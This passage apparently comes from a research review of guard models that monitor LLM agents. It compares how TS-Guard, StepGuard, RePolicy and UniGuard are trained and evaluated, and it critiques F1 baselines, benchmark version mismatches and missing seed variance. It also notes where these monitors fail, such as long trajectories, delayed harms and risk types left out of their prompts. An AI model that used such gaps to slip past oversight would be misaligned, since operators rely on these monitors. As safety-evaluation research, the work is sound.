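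- **Reward.** StepGuard's gated reward pays nothing without the right verdict, and its untrained base model misses most attacks. It therefore depends more on SFT to get started than TS-Guard does with its additive reward.
- **Training data.** TS-Guard's training data are much narrower than StepGuard's, which come from a pool that uses about 5,000 different tools. SFT on a narrow dataset is more likely to teach habits that fail elsewhere.

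The tests also differ. Most of Mou and colleagues' test steps come from domains or datasets outside the training data, which would expose such habits. Among the content guards, ProGuard did about as well without SFT as with it, while GSPR did better with it, so there is no general rule about whether SFT helps.

### How much a better prompt would have done

TS-Guard had no SFT, so comparing it with its untrained base model should show the full effect of reinforcement learning. That effect looks very large in the original paper, where accuracy on the AgentDojo steps rose from 44.0% for the untrained Qwen2.5 model to 91.7% for TS-Guard.

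Zheng and colleagues later tested both models on the same 1,220 steps. TS-Guard again scored 91.7% with its own prompt, but the untrained model scored 83.0% with Zheng and colleagues' prompt, so the gain shrank from 48 points to 9. On the AgentHarm steps, the gain was only 3 points, from 73.1% to 76.2%.

Part of the difference comes from the middle rating, "controversial". The untrained model gave many steps this rating, and its accuracy was 44.0% in strict mode but 74.7% in loose mode. Zheng and colleagues' prompt also differs, since they request a safe-or-unsafe verdict and state that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe. Reinforcement learning did improve TS-Guard, but clearer instructions could produce much of the gain it appeared to add on AgentDojo.

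### From single steps to whole trajectories

TS-Guard's skill carries over to some whole trajectories but not to others. Zheng and colleagues' results for it were as follows (in per cent):

| Test set | What the guard judges | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo steps | One proposed action | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| R-Judge | Whole trajectory | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| ASSEBench, security part | Whole trajectory | 79.2 | 76.8 |
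| ATBench | Whole trajectory | 56.6 | 21.8 |

The ATBench scores imply that TS-Guard caught only about one unsafe trajectory in eight. One likely reason is that it was trained and prompted to judge whether the current action is safe, while an ATBench label covers everything the agent did. If an agent forwards a bank statement and then writes a harmless summary, "safe" is correct for the last action even though the trajectory is unsafe. *ATBench* has no labels for individual steps, so it can't show how often this happened.

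Whole-trajectory labels can't fully explain TS-Guard's lower score on ATBench, because R-Judge and ASSEBench also use them and TS-Guard did much better on those benchmarks. ATBench trajectories are long, averaging about nine turns and 3,950 tokens, and some contain a danger that only takes effect much later. TS-Guard's training inputs were limited to 4,096 tokens, including the instructions and tool descriptions. ATBench also covers risks such as corrupted tool feedback and unreliable information, while TS-Guard's prompt describes only malicious users and planted instructions.

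StepGuard avoids part of this problem because half of its training examples are single steps and half are whole trajectories. Its accuracy on ATBench was 71.2%.

Mou and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because earlier research found that it generalises better than SFT. An experiment with StepGuard shows that SFT can generalise fairly well too. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a version on only two of the eight sources of risk, malicious users and indirect prompt injection. On ATBench trajectories with the other six, it reached 74.9% accuracy, against 49.6% for the untrained model and 76.8% for a version fine-tuned on all eight. This is a fairly mild test of transfer because their data engine takes its risk types from ATBench, so the training and test trajectories are similar in design.

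### What a guard scores by flagging everything

If a share $p$ of the test cases is unsafe, a guard that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A guard that flags everything would average 79.8 over RePolicy's six test sets. Of the 19 outside systems that *RePolicy* tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 averaged higher. AgentDoG, the best earlier specialised guard in the comparison, averaged 79.69. On OpenAgentSafety, flagging everything would score 79.1, and neither RePolicy nor any of the outside systems reached that score.

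AgentDoG did better than flagging everything on ATBench, scoring 87.93 against 66.7. But on HINTBench, its score of 90.25 matches, to two decimal places, the score for flagging everything, so it may have flagged all 709 trajectories. Without AgentHazard, which has no safe trajectories, RePolicy averages 85.9 and flagging everything averages 75.8. RePolicy's lead is therefore real, but the mean F1 ranks the systems below it poorly.

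F1 also depends on how common unsafe cases are. A guard that catches 80% of unsafe cases and flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 84 when half the cases are unsafe, 88 when 82% are, as in HINTBench, and 14 when only 1% are, as might happen in ordinary use. Reporting accuracy separately for safe and unsafe cases avoids this dependence. The average of the two accuracies is 50% for any guard that always gives the same answer. The software that scored RePolicy already keeps the counts needed to calculate them.

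### One test set, very different scores

GPT-5.4 has an F1 of 96.83 on ATBench in *RePolicy* and 69.8 in Zheng and colleagues' paper. Both tests used 1,000 trajectories, on which it made about 32 errors in the first case and 341 in the second. A third set of results comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, who present a small guard trained on several versions of each safety case. The table shows the F1 on ATBench for models that appear in at least two of the papers:

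| Model | *RePolicy* | Zheng and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.83 | 69.8 | not tested |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 87.93 | 68.8 | 71.10 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 89.43 | not tested | 60.47 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 58.28 | not tested | 8.28 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 66.79 | 7.3 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 75.79 | 32.3 | not tested |

*RePolicy* reports higher scores for every model, while the other two papers report similar scores for AgentDoG. The prompts explain some of the difference, since *RePolicy* gave general-purpose models a short prompt and Zheng and colleagues gave them a longer one with explicit decision rules. But AgentDoG's scores also differ by 19 points between these two papers, even though both used its own prompt.

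The trajectories probably differ. *RePolicy* lists exactly 500 unsafe ones. In Zheng and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard had an accuracy of 53.2% and an F1 of 7.3, which is possible only if at most 487 of the 1,000 trajectories are unsafe, assuming every case was scored. A difference of 13 labels is far too small to explain the gap, but it means the two sets are not identical. The way each group converted the trajectories into text could also matter.

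ATBench has more than one version, so a score on it means little unless the paper specifies which one it used. In *AgentDoG*, GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% accuracy on the earlier set of 500 trajectories, while Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 66.52 for the same model. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) adds two more versions, for agents that run in OpenClaw and Codex.

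Other test sets have the same problem. For R-Judge, *RePolicy* used 1,242 trajectories and Zheng and colleagues used 564. GPT-5.4 scored 87.44 in *RePolicy* and 92.4 in Zheng and colleagues' paper. Neither paper tested the other's guard, so RePolicy's 99.40 on ATBench and StepGuard's 71.2 are almost no help in judging which guard is better.

### A recent guard trained without reinforcement learning

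Pham and colleagues' guard, UniGuard, has only 0.6 billion parameters and uses no reinforcement learning. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rewrote each in several forms, including a user prompt, a conversation, an agent's run and a run with several agents. Training then combined three objectives:

1. The guard should label each version correctly as safe or unsafe.
2. Versions of the same case with the same label should have similar internal representations, and other cases should have different ones. This is called contrastive learning.
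3. The guard's confidence should match how reliably it labels the other versions of the case, with a larger penalty for too much confidence than for too little.

Training the smallest Qwen3Guard model with UniGuard's method raised its mean F1 from 23.6 to 68.7 across ATBench and two tests of whether a guard can apply a given policy. Ordinary supervised training on the new data raised it to 55.7 by itself, more than two thirds of the total gain. A large improvement over the starting model therefore doesn't show that a guard needed reinforcement learning.

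UniGuard's F1 on ATBench is 66.40 and GPT-5.2's is 66.52, but a guard that flags every trajectory would get about 66.7 if half of them are unsafe. Pham and colleagues don't report accuracy, so it is unclear how well either model tells safe trajectories from unsafe ones. On PolicyGuardBench, one of the policy tests, UniGuard scored 64.78, about five points more than it would get by flagging everything.

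The trained guard's confidence scores are more clearly useful. On ATBench, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 49.2 for the original model and 33.6 for AgentDoG. An operator could use these scores to send doubtful cases to a person or a larger model. However, a small gap does not prove good judgement, because a guard that guessed at random and always reported 50% confidence would have almost no gap on a balanced set.

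This October 2026 comparison leaves out TS-Guard, StepGuard and RePolicy, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning would have done better than UniGuard's supervised objectives.

### One training run for each result

None of the three papers on guards trained by reinforcement learning reports confidence intervals for its comparison of training stages, or results from repeating the training with different random seeds. Zheng and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores varied by less than one point, but this measures only the noise in testing.

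An experiment that removed 186 of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples gives a rough idea of how much training results can vary. Those examples used tools that resembled the ones in the test sets, so removing them should have made the guard slightly worse, if it had any effect. Instead, the guard's average accuracy over four test sets rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. That 1.7-point difference is about as large as the 1.8 points that plain GRPO added to SFT, and more than twice the 0.7 points that Balance-GRPO added to plain GRPO.
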